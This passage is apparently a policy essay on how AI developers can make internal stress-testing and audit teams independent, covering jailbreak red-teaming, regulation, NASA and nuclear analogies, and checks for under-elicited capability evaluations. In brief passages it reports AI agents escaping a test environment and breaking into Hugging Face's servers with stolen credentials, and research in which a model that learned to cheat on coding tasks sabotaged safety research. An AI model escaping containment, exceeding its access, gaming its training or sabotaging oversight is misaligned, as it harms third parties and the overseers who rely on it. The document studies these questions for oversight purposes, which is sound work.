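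In February 2026, Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. It declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. This is stronger evidence than a promise in a policy, because Anthropic had fixed the comparison in advance. But the company also judged the result, and a reviewer would want to know how it compared the severity of different jailbreaks.

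### Six other developers

Other large developers have published frameworks that describe who reviews safety findings. The table covers the 2025 versions. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may assign the roles differently.

| Company and document | Who reviews the findings | Who decides or oversees | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Unnamed internal staff; sometimes outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust receive the report | Not mentioned |
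| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | No stated role in the release procedure |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The same councils approve the response plan | No stated role in the release procedure |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | Executive officers or their delegates | The framework is subject to internal audit |
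| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | Senior leaders | No stated role in the release procedure |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Evaluators report to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and lawyers | Senior leadership | No stated role in the release procedure |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | "Risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks | Not spelled out | No stated role in the release procedure |

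OpenAI has the most clearly defined internal reviewer of the six. Its Safety Advisory Group examines evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information about these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At least one of the group's reviews is documented. In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company reported that the group had reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level, even after this training.

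However, the Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders and advises other leaders. It can weigh the evidence it receives, but its formal role differs from that of a team assigned to repeat the tests and try to break them. The same is true of Google DeepMind's councils. A senior committee has more authority than a stress-testing team but probably less time to read transcripts. A developer could use both, with the stress-testing team sending its findings to the committee.

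Amazon's framework requires the people who run evaluations to report any model that passes a critical threshold directly to the senior vice president for the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safeguards before deciding whether to deploy the model. The security and legal officers are somewhat removed from the product, but the procedure depends on the evaluators recognising that the model passed the threshold. It would not catch a result that was too low because of poor elicitation.

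Microsoft has gone furthest in connecting its framework with internal audit. The framework falls under the company's wider corporate governance procedures, which include independent internal audit and board oversight, so auditors can examine how the company handles catastrophic risk. The framework doesn't specify how often they will do so or whether they will check the quality of evaluations as well as the paperwork, and a general statement like this is not evidence that an audit has taken place.

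Large listed companies usually have internal auditors, but mainly for reasons other than AI safety. US law requires the management of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and the New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft trade and where Anthropic applied to list, has no such rule. A company can therefore have a capable audit department that has never examined a dangerous-capability evaluation. Outsiders would need to see the board-approved audit plan to find out, and companies rarely publish these plans.

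### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which might cause large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

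Commitment 8 of that chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles that closely resemble the three lines with a board above them:

- **Oversight:** the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- **Ownership:** executives and operational teams manage the risks from the company's models.
- **Support and monitoring:** other staff help the owners and check on their work.
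- **Assurance:** someone tells the board or equivalent body whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate.

The code lets companies fit these roles to their own structure, but it describes one arrangement that the regulator will presume sufficient. A board committee has oversight, and the executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and must not also run research or product development. A chief audit executive or similar person provides assurance, with help from an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, where appropriate, from outsiders.

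The code therefore encourages internal audit without strictly requiring it. A signatory can choose another structure, but someone must still provide assurance. Gomez and colleagues emphasise that the code requires the company to report the results to its board or an equivalent body but lets it choose who does the work. This could be a small internal team, an outside firm, or a mixture of the two. This flexibility is useful while few auditors understand frontier AI, but it also lets a company give a modest compliance team a title that overstates its role.

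Commitment 8 does not require a stress-testing team. The support and monitoring role comes closest, because the person in charge of it must be separate from the people building the models. Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and assessors are independent enough to be unbiased. A company could meet these expectations with a risk department that reads reports and asks questions but never tries to make an evaluation fail.

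The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties took effect into compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that explains how they have allocated the four roles, but they don't have to publish all of it. The AI Office may therefore know who provides assurance at a company when the public does not. Anthropic, for example, handles regulatory requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so it may have filled the assurance role even though the policy doesn't mention internal audit.

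### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main governance duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and what internal governance practices it uses to ensure that it follows its processes.

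The law requires neither an adversarial team nor an internal audit function. A developer could describe a safety committee that meets before each release, and it would not have to add anyone who tests the committee's evidence or reports independently to the board. But a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which makes some of its own promises legal duties. If the developer promises in its framework that a stress-testing team will review every new model, skipping a review becomes a legal problem.

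This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer with a good review team may leave the team out of its framework so that it can reorganise the team or miss a review without breaking the law. Whether a promise is enforceable also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so a commitment that appears only in its voluntary policy is not automatically part of the framework that California can enforce.

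New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. As amended, it closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers their internal governance, but they will not need an adversarial review team or an internal audit function. They will have to report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, where internal audit is routine.

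## Giving reviewers independence, access and a route to the board

A company that sets up an adversarial review team has to decide whom its head reports to, how much it may see, and what happens when executives disagree with it. The EU's code and the American state laws leave most of these decisions to the company. NASA and the nuclear power industry have faced the same choices for decades, and each has had an accident or a near miss while its reviewers were in place.

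### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had hit the left wing and made a hole in its heat-resistant leading edge. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and wanted to know how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, none of which produced any.

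The investigators traced part of the failure to the way NASA paid for safety work. After the Challenger accident of 1986, a presidential commission had told NASA to create a safety office with real authority. The office NASA created at headquarters mainly set policy and gave advice. The safety staff who worked on the shuttle depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, so the programme had a lot of control over how much scrutiny it received. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but went along with the analysis. They usually had less information and analytical support than the engineers they would have had to contradict.

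The investigators also found that managers had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe, but now the worried engineers had to show that it was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures. A stress-tester who suspects under-elicitation would face the same problem if the company wanted evidence of danger before providing the computing power to look for it.

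The Board recommended an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Such an authority would have much more power than a review team, because it would take some decisions away from the programme manager.

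NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to "warrant holders", individual engineers responsible for particular systems. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, the agency replaced that scheme with separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health, funded from outside the programmes' budgets. Managers still ran their programmes, but a technical authority who disagreed with a manager could appeal, if necessary up to the administrator.

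The new system had a serious test in June 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could inspect the shuttle in orbit and shelter in the International Space Station if they found damage, so the foam threatened the vehicle more than the people. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely.

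One safe flight is poor evidence that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 1% chance of disaster will nearly always succeed. But he knew he was overruling his two most senior technical advisers, he had to explain why, and the public found out about the disagreement. In 2003 the engineers' doubts had mostly stayed in emails and side conversations.

### Nuclear oversight and Davis-Besse

Nuclear plants have several layers of review. US regulations require quality assurance staff to have enough authority, freedom and independence from cost and schedule to raise problems. Operators also have committees of experienced people who review safety questions. The US industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to conduct a peer review of each plant.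 The reviewers know the work and do not answer to the plant's managers, and their ratings can affect the plant's insurance costs. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989, organises similar reviews internationally.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had quality auditors, a company review board and visits from INPO. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick remained at that spot, and it was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold in the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing its coolant.

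There had been signs for years. Staff saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. Rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that by late 2001 workers were changing them every day or two. In 1990, staff had proposed cutting openings to make the lid easier to inspect and clean, but managers repeatedly put the work off.

The plant's reviewers failed partly because they trusted its records. An engineer recorded that staff had cleaned the lid as planned in 2000, although deposits remained on it. Quality auditors then praised the engineers for persisting in cleaning it. The auditors could have asked for the video of the lid. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later concluded that managers had put production first and done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator. The reviewers had come to share those standards, and they saw boric acid on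 the lid as a familiar maintenance nuisance. A review board that meets a few times a year and hears mainly from plant managers is unlikely to notice a problem the managers now overlook.

Outside reviewers also missed the corrosion, including INPO's teams and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors stationed at the plant. In 2001 the Commission had asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but it then allowed Davis-Besse to keep running until mid-February 2002. The plant stayed shut for about two years. FirstEnergy created the post of vice-president for oversight, with access to the nuclear committee of its board.

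The Columbia accident is good evidence that reviewers should be funded separately from the programme they review. Davis-Besse suggests that separate funding is not enough, because its reviewers had a fair amount of formal independence and still accepted other people's account of the evidence.

### Appointing, funding and paying the team

The simplest arrangement is for the executive in charge of research to appoint the head of the review team. That executive can recognise a good researcher and get the team into the right meetings, but usually wants the model released and can replace a head who keeps finding problems. The chief executive is somewhat more independent, though still under commercial pressure. Directors are more independent still, but they work part-time and may not be able to judge whether a candidate is good at machine learning.

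A reasonable compromise is for the chief executive to propose a candidate and for a board committee to approve the appointment and any later dismissal. EU banking law has a similar rule: a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could give this approval. The company could still dismiss an incompetent reviewer, but executives would have to justify the decision to people whose work the reviewer had not criticised. The protection should also cover the team's members, since an executive who can't remove the head could still dismiss or reassign the people who do the experiments.

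A stress-testing team's budget has to cover computing power as well as salaries. Even a team of excellent researchers is in much the same position as the shuttle's safety staff if it must ask the evaluation team for every hour of computing. The case for letting the first line pay is that it knows what the tests cost and has a reason to avoid waste. A company could instead limit waste by giving the review team a fixed yearly allocation of computing and letting it lend out what it does not need in a quiet month.

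Bonuses for meeting release dates would undermine the team. Bonuses for each flaw found would lead reviewers to report many trivial flaws and skip the hard investigation that might find nothing. Someone outside the research organisation should therefore judge how thorough the work was. Pay should also match what the first line earns, since Arndorfer and Minto found that banks were losing expertise from the second line because the first line paid more.

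Company shares are harder to deal with. If a large part of reviewers' pay is in shares, a finding that delays an important model could cost them a lot of money. Paying them in cash would remove most of the conflict, but if the shares are rising quickly, the best researchers may prefer to join the teams that build models.

### What the team sees and whether it can delay a release

A company can let reviewers see everything by default or make them request each item. The argument for making them ask is security, because results about biological weapons are dangerous in themselves, details of a model's design are valuable to competitors, and every extra reader is another possible leak. But reviewers can only ask for what they know exists. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, the written record looked fine, and the useful evidence was the physical condition of the reactor's lid.

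To check an AI evaluation, reviewers need the raw transcripts, including those from failed and abandoned runs, and the model itself, with and without its safeguards. A stress-testing team with standing access to these can check a claim without first persuading the person who made it to help. The company can record what the reviewers open and keep information they rarely need, such as the weights, behind tighter controls. Internal auditors need sensitive information too, though they can often work from less of it.

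There are three main options for the team's authority over a release. If the team can only advise, responsibility stays clearly with the chief executive, and reviewers have less reason to soften a finding for fear of its consequences. But executives can ignore advice, particularly when it arrives two days before a launch.

A veto makes the team much harder to ignore. But each release it doesn't veto then looks like one it approved, and the team's leader would face enormous pressure. A reviewer with a serious but uncertain doubt might also leave it out of the review to avoid blocking a product worth billions of dollars.

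A limited hold seems better to me than either extreme would be in most companies.

The team could, for example, delay a release for ten days, which is long enough to rerun a doubtful evaluation, and the chief executive could then go ahead only by giving written reasons. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major release every 110 days, so a ten-day hold on every release would take up about 9% of the cycle. A team that used its hold every time would soon lose its colleagues' goodwill, so the company might limit how often the team could use it without the board's agreement.

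### When management rejects a finding

Executives will sometimes be right to reject a finding. The reviewers may have misunderstood the test, or the flaw may be too small to affect the decision. The company still needs a record of what the reviewers found, what management replied and who made the decision, so that people can check later which side was right.

If a disagreement stays among executives, the board hears about it only if the people who rejected the finding choose to mention it, although reviewers may write more bluntly when they know that few people will read their work. Directors should get the reviewers' own words alongside management's reply, because a summary by either side will tend to favour its author. They don't need to see every argument about a marking sheet. The head of the review team could decide which disagreements are serious enough to send to the board, and meet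 the directors regularly without executives present so that talking to them is routine.

The directors may share the executives' interest in a release, which is a reason to report the reviewers' findings to someone outside the company as well. British nuclear operators must consult a nuclear safety committee, and if they intend to reject its advice, they must notify the regulator and explain why. An AI developer could voluntarily adopt a similar rule, with an outside evaluator or a government institute in the regulator's place. Publishing the findings would put more pressure on executives, but some findings would help attackers, and reviewers might start writing for the public.

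### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

NASA's technical authority could control waivers because the shuttle had thousands of written requirements. AI developers have few agreed standards for what makes an evaluation good enough. A technical authority at an AI developer would have to write many of the standards it enforced, and the first line could reasonably dispute them.

AI developers also face more competition than NASA or nuclear operators. NASA had no rival about to launch a better shuttle, and nuclear operators gain little by hiding a maintenance method from one another. Nuclear operators also share a strong interest in preventing accidents, since a meltdown at one plant can turn the public against all of them. AI developers might suffer together after a catastrophe too, but they compete on the very methods that a visiting peer reviewer would need to see. An INPO for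 AI would need strict rules about what information reviewers could take back to their own companies.

A shuttle launch was a single event with a date, and a reactor stays much the same for years, but a developer may use an AI model internally long before selling access to it and may keep changing it afterwards. A right to delay the public release would not prevent harm that the model causes inside the company before then. Nuclear operators also have a regulator that can shut them down, so their managers have a reason to listen to internal critics before the regulator acts. AI companies have less to fear from their regulators, so they depend more on the board to make managers listen.

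### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The clearest recent dispute about reviewers' independence began with a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

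About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had also helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Their jobs mixed first-line and second-line work, and none of them was an internal auditor.

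OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details. On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. It also notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had other reasons to worry about leaks.

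The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to the press and said that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their explanations differ from person to person:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies still taking shape while he worked.
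- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

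On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 groups of questions and asked for answers by November 13, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. Constantin also writes that the company had reportedly searched the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages when talking on Signal to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

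Someone hiding a leak would probably use disappearing messages, but many people also use them out of ordinary caution. Without details of the alleged violations, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct, dissent or both.

Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers also said that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, it is the more important of the two episodes for anyone designing a review team, because executives with the power to act on the warning put the schedule first. Managers who did not want pictures of Columbia's wing had likewise failed to act on engineers' requests for them. A duty to send rejected safety findings to the board might have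 given the directors a chance to intervene.

Even if OpenAI was right about every violation, the dismissals may lead other reviewers who can't see the evidence to conclude that talking to an outside evaluator is dangerous. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Clear rules would also protect the company, since it could then point to the rule that somebody broke. A board committee could also review any proposed dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect, which would convince the remaining staff more than a statement from the executives involved would.

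### Anthropic's policy on reporting non-compliance

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to protect people who made such reports from retaliation. Reports would normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company also promised a way to escalate them to the board if they concerned the officer's own conduct. This partly answers the worry about an employee who objects to something the officer did.

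Anthropic released an updated reporting policy internally in February 2026 and published it on March 24. The update added reporting channels and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also let employees ask informally about possible violations. This could be useful because an employee who notices an odd test result may want to know whether it matters before accusing a colleague.

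AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, analysed Anthropic's reporting policy, although some details may have changed with the update. It found that people can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but research partners and organisations that evaluate its models can apparently use it too. Their access matters because an outside evaluator may see a problem that nobody inside wants to raise.

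AIWI also points out that this whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The narrow scope has become more limiting since version 3.0 replaced some firm commitments with public goals and written arguments. An employee might think a risk report is badly wrong but be unable to name a commitment the company has broken.

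Anonymity also offers limited protection in a small team. If only three people saw a transcript, a report about it comes close to identifying who wrote the report. Retaliation can be hard to prove when it consists of being given dull work or left out of meetings. An anonymous reporting line is a useful backup, but a stress-tester should not need one to tell the board that an evaluation is weak.

### Will an internal team question the company's strategy?

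Even well-protected reviewers may avoid the most important questions. Hubinger's team was looking for mistakes in Anthropic's approach to safety, and he asked publicly what the company should be doing differently. One respondent thought it plausible that the team would not really challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy.

The respondent gave the "Sleeper Agents" work as an example. Anthropic was already investing heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as another way to catch deceptive models, so showing that safety training could fail supported its existing strategy. It would have been more uncomfortable to show that interpretability itself fails against a model built to evade it, or that AI systems doing alignment research can make subtle mistakes that seriously affect the results and that people consistently miss. The respondent also thought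 that Anthropic acted as though models were quite unlikely to be scheming, with a chance of perhaps 3%, and that strong evidence that scheming was more likely might change its whole approach. The respondent also praised the team's work and wanted it to continue.

Hubinger had said in advance that he would read all the responses but probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. This is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the team had already raised these points internally. Some of the team's later research does come closer to the company's core assumptions. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments also became more broadly misaligned and sometimes sabotaged safety research. The training was not quite ordinary, because the researchers had first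 taught the model about the cheats. They also found ways to prevent the effect. The results were still evidence about the company's own methods, not only about a flaw that researchers had planted.

The objection probably has some force for any internal team. People who think a company's whole strategy is a mistake are less likely to join it, and those who come to think so may leave. The respondent suggested that reviewers should write their own case that the company's models are dangerous and make the first line argue against it, so that the first line doesn't always set the terms of the debate. The board could also ask the team once a year which belief, if false, would most change the company's plans, and then fund a serious attempt to disprove it.

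### How an outsider can recognise a captured team

Outsiders rarely see a review team's internal comments, but they can see some signs of capture. The most informative is probably a long record of reviews that never change anything. Over ten releases, an effective team should have caused at least one repeated test, narrower claim or delay that the company is willing to describe. A company with very good evaluators would have fewer such examples, so their absence justifies questions but doesn't prove capture.

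The wording of a published review can also help show whether the reviewers did their own work. Those who did can usually name a test they ran or a transcript that worried them. If a review only restates the company's argument and calls it reasonable, the reviewers may have read nothing else. Quality auditors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant praised a cleaning job that nobody had finished.

Changes over time can reveal more than any single document. A company might stop publishing its reviewers' opinions, move the team under the head of product, or leave the team's top job empty through several releases. Reviewers might leave in quick succession, or former reviewers might turn out to have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, and if it does, the company should find it easy to explain.

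Outsiders can also ask a company who can dismiss the team's head, when the head last met the directors without executives present, and how many of the team's serious findings management rejected in the past year. The answers wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor. If the company can't answer, the team is probably less independent than its name suggests.

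## Checking whether capability evaluations understate a model

Alarming evaluation results get more scrutiny than reassuring ones. Safeguards and delays are expensive, so people who want to release a model will look for mistakes in a test that suggests it is dangerous, but they have little reason to question a result they hoped for. A stress-testing team can supply the missing scrutiny by reviewing the evaluators' reasoning step by step. The team checks whether the evaluators imagined the right danger, whether the tasks represent it, whether they got the model's best performance, whether they decided beforehand what score would be worrying, and whether the score supports what the company now says. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe.

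### The threat model and the tasks

A threat model is an account of who might use an AI model to cause harm and how they would do it. A stress-tester should ask for a written copy that gives its date, lists the experts the evaluators consulted and describes where those experts disagreed. Anthropic reported in May 2024 that experts could reasonably disagree about how new capabilities might cause harm, even in fairly established fields such as biological and nuclear weapons. A document that records no disagreement probably rests on one or two opinions. The stress-tester can also ask a different expert, who has not read the company's version, to outline the most likely routes to harm, and then check which of them the company left out.

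Threat models are often too narrow. For example, when METR reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it could automate all of it. A model might fail every test of full automation and still contribute to the danger those tests were meant to detect.

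A company can also improve its threat model without updating its tests. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it was worried about. After a change like that, a stress-tester should check whether the evaluations changed too, because low scores on a test built for the old wording may no longer mean much.

The most useful evidence about the tasks is a list that matches each one to a step in the threat model and gives the scores of people who have tried it. If working virologists solve only 20% of a set of problems, a model that solves 15% does nearly as well as they do, so its score is not low. Anthropic found that quick back-and-forth with experts was especially good at exposing tests of the wrong difficulty and tasks "divorced from the threat model".

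Evaluators often choose tasks because they are easy to mark. A model could do badly on recall questions about pathogens and still be very good at working out why a culture died, which may be the help a beginner most needs.

Bad marking can lower a score as well. A stress-tester should read a random sample of the failed attempts and sort them by cause. The model may have lacked the knowledge to answer, but it may also have refused, run out of time, had a tool fail, or given a correct answer that the marking program rejected. If a model scores 40% against a warning line of 50%, and a quarter of its failures turn out to be correct answers marked wrong, its real score is 55%, which is above the line.

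### How hard the evaluators tried

Elicitation works only if evaluators want the model to succeed. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that good testing involves "a concerted effort to pass evaluations". It had in mind a well-resourced attacker who has stolen the weights and can train the model further.

The stress-tester should ask for a log of every technique the evaluators tried, including those that didn't help, and the score each produced. The log should also record what tools and how much time the model had, and whether the evaluators used a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. A particularly useful detail is whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If three successive weeks of work produced scores of 20%, 31% and 40%, then 40% is a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators commonly stop because they reach the deadline or the score looks reassuring, and they sometimes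 leave out basic techniques, as Anthropic found in its 2024 review.

Evaluators may admit that a test understates a model's capability. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic described one test of that model as "under-elicited" enough to undermine confidence in the results, and had no alternative test. The test was meant to show whether the model could choose the best frequency for rare harmful actions. A stress-tester should treat a result like this as missing, because a low score on an unreliable test doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

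No amount of work can completely rule out that an evaluation understates a model's capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not guarantee finding all of a model's relevant capabilities, and that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit an ability from training the model to have it. With enough specialised training, many harmless models could become dangerous. Evaluators therefore need a budget for elicitation, which should be based on how much money, skill and time the attacker in the threat model would use. People can argue usefully about that budget, whereas they may never agree on whether the evaluators did "enough".

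### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts is the easiest part of the budget to calculate. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts, and the developer's warning threshold is a 50% chance of success. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Verdict at a 50% threshold | Chance of completing five such steps, with this many attempts at each |
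|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Below | 0.001% |
| 7 | 52% | Above | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | Above | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | Above | 52% |

Two teams could test the same model on the same task with the same threshold and reach opposite verdicts because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. Both teams' calculations would be correct, but the threshold would be incomplete because it didn't specify the number of attempts. The last column matters for projects with several stages. With one attempt at each of five steps, the chance of success is one in 100,000, but with 20 attempts at each, success is slightly more likely than not.

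These figures assume that every attempt is independent and has the same 10% chance of success. This assumption is realistic when someone restarts the same task with the same prompt and the model's answers vary at random. It can be badly wrong when the 10% is an average over many tasks, as in the earlier example of 50 laboratory-planning problems. An attacker who can't recognise a correct answer and picks one of the ten at random still has only a 10% chance of being right. The last column also assumes that the attacker can check each step before starting the next.

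The attacker must also be able to make all those attempts. A company might ban a customer after the third suspicious request, while someone who stole the weights could try thousands of times. The right number of attempts therefore depends on whether the threat is a customer or a thief, and a developer worried about both needs a separate verdict for each.

The 10% success rate is an estimate. If evaluators saw two successes in 20 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts could then be anywhere from about 12% to 98%. A stress-tester who finds a sample this small should first ask for more attempts.

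### The threshold and the conclusion

To check whether the evaluators fixed their threshold before the test, the stress-tester should ask for a dated document with its editing history and compare the dates of the edits with the date of the first results, including pilot results. Changes made after the first results usually look reasonable. For example, an evaluator might drop a problem as unfair or decide that only a complete set of instructions counts as a success. Either change might be right, so the stress-tester can score the same transcripts under the old and new rules and report both verdicts.

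A threshold set in advance can still be vague. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy defined its threshold for automated research partly as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers are twice as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without capabilities improving twice as fast. In April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is probably harder to meet, though it said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

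Anthropic no longer decides in advance which scores would be alarming, but before seeing any scores, stress-testers can still write down which results would change their minds. They can ask the evaluators to do the same.

The company may then draw a conclusion its evidence does not support. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

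METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Stress-testers should likewise give separate opinions on whether a conclusion is true and whether the company has shown that it is. If they approve a bad argument because its conclusion happens to be right, the company will probably use the same argument for the next model, when the conclusion may be wrong.

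### The comments on Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic's stress-testing team commented on possible under-elicitation in the Claude 3 Opus tests. The comments went to the board and, in summary, to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but Anthropic has not published them. Outsiders don't know which evaluations the team doubted, how much higher it thought the scores could have been, or whether anyone repeated a test as a result. They also don't know what the directors asked or how much of the team's doubt the government summary included. The missing techniques that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 may be what the team was concerned about, but the company did not link the two.

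The case is still useful evidence that a second-line team's doubts can reach a board and a government department, but it doesn't show whether the doubts were correct or changed a decision. Anthropic could probably answer both questions safely by publishing the techniques the team found missing and any scores from before and after the evaluators added them.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers can find it

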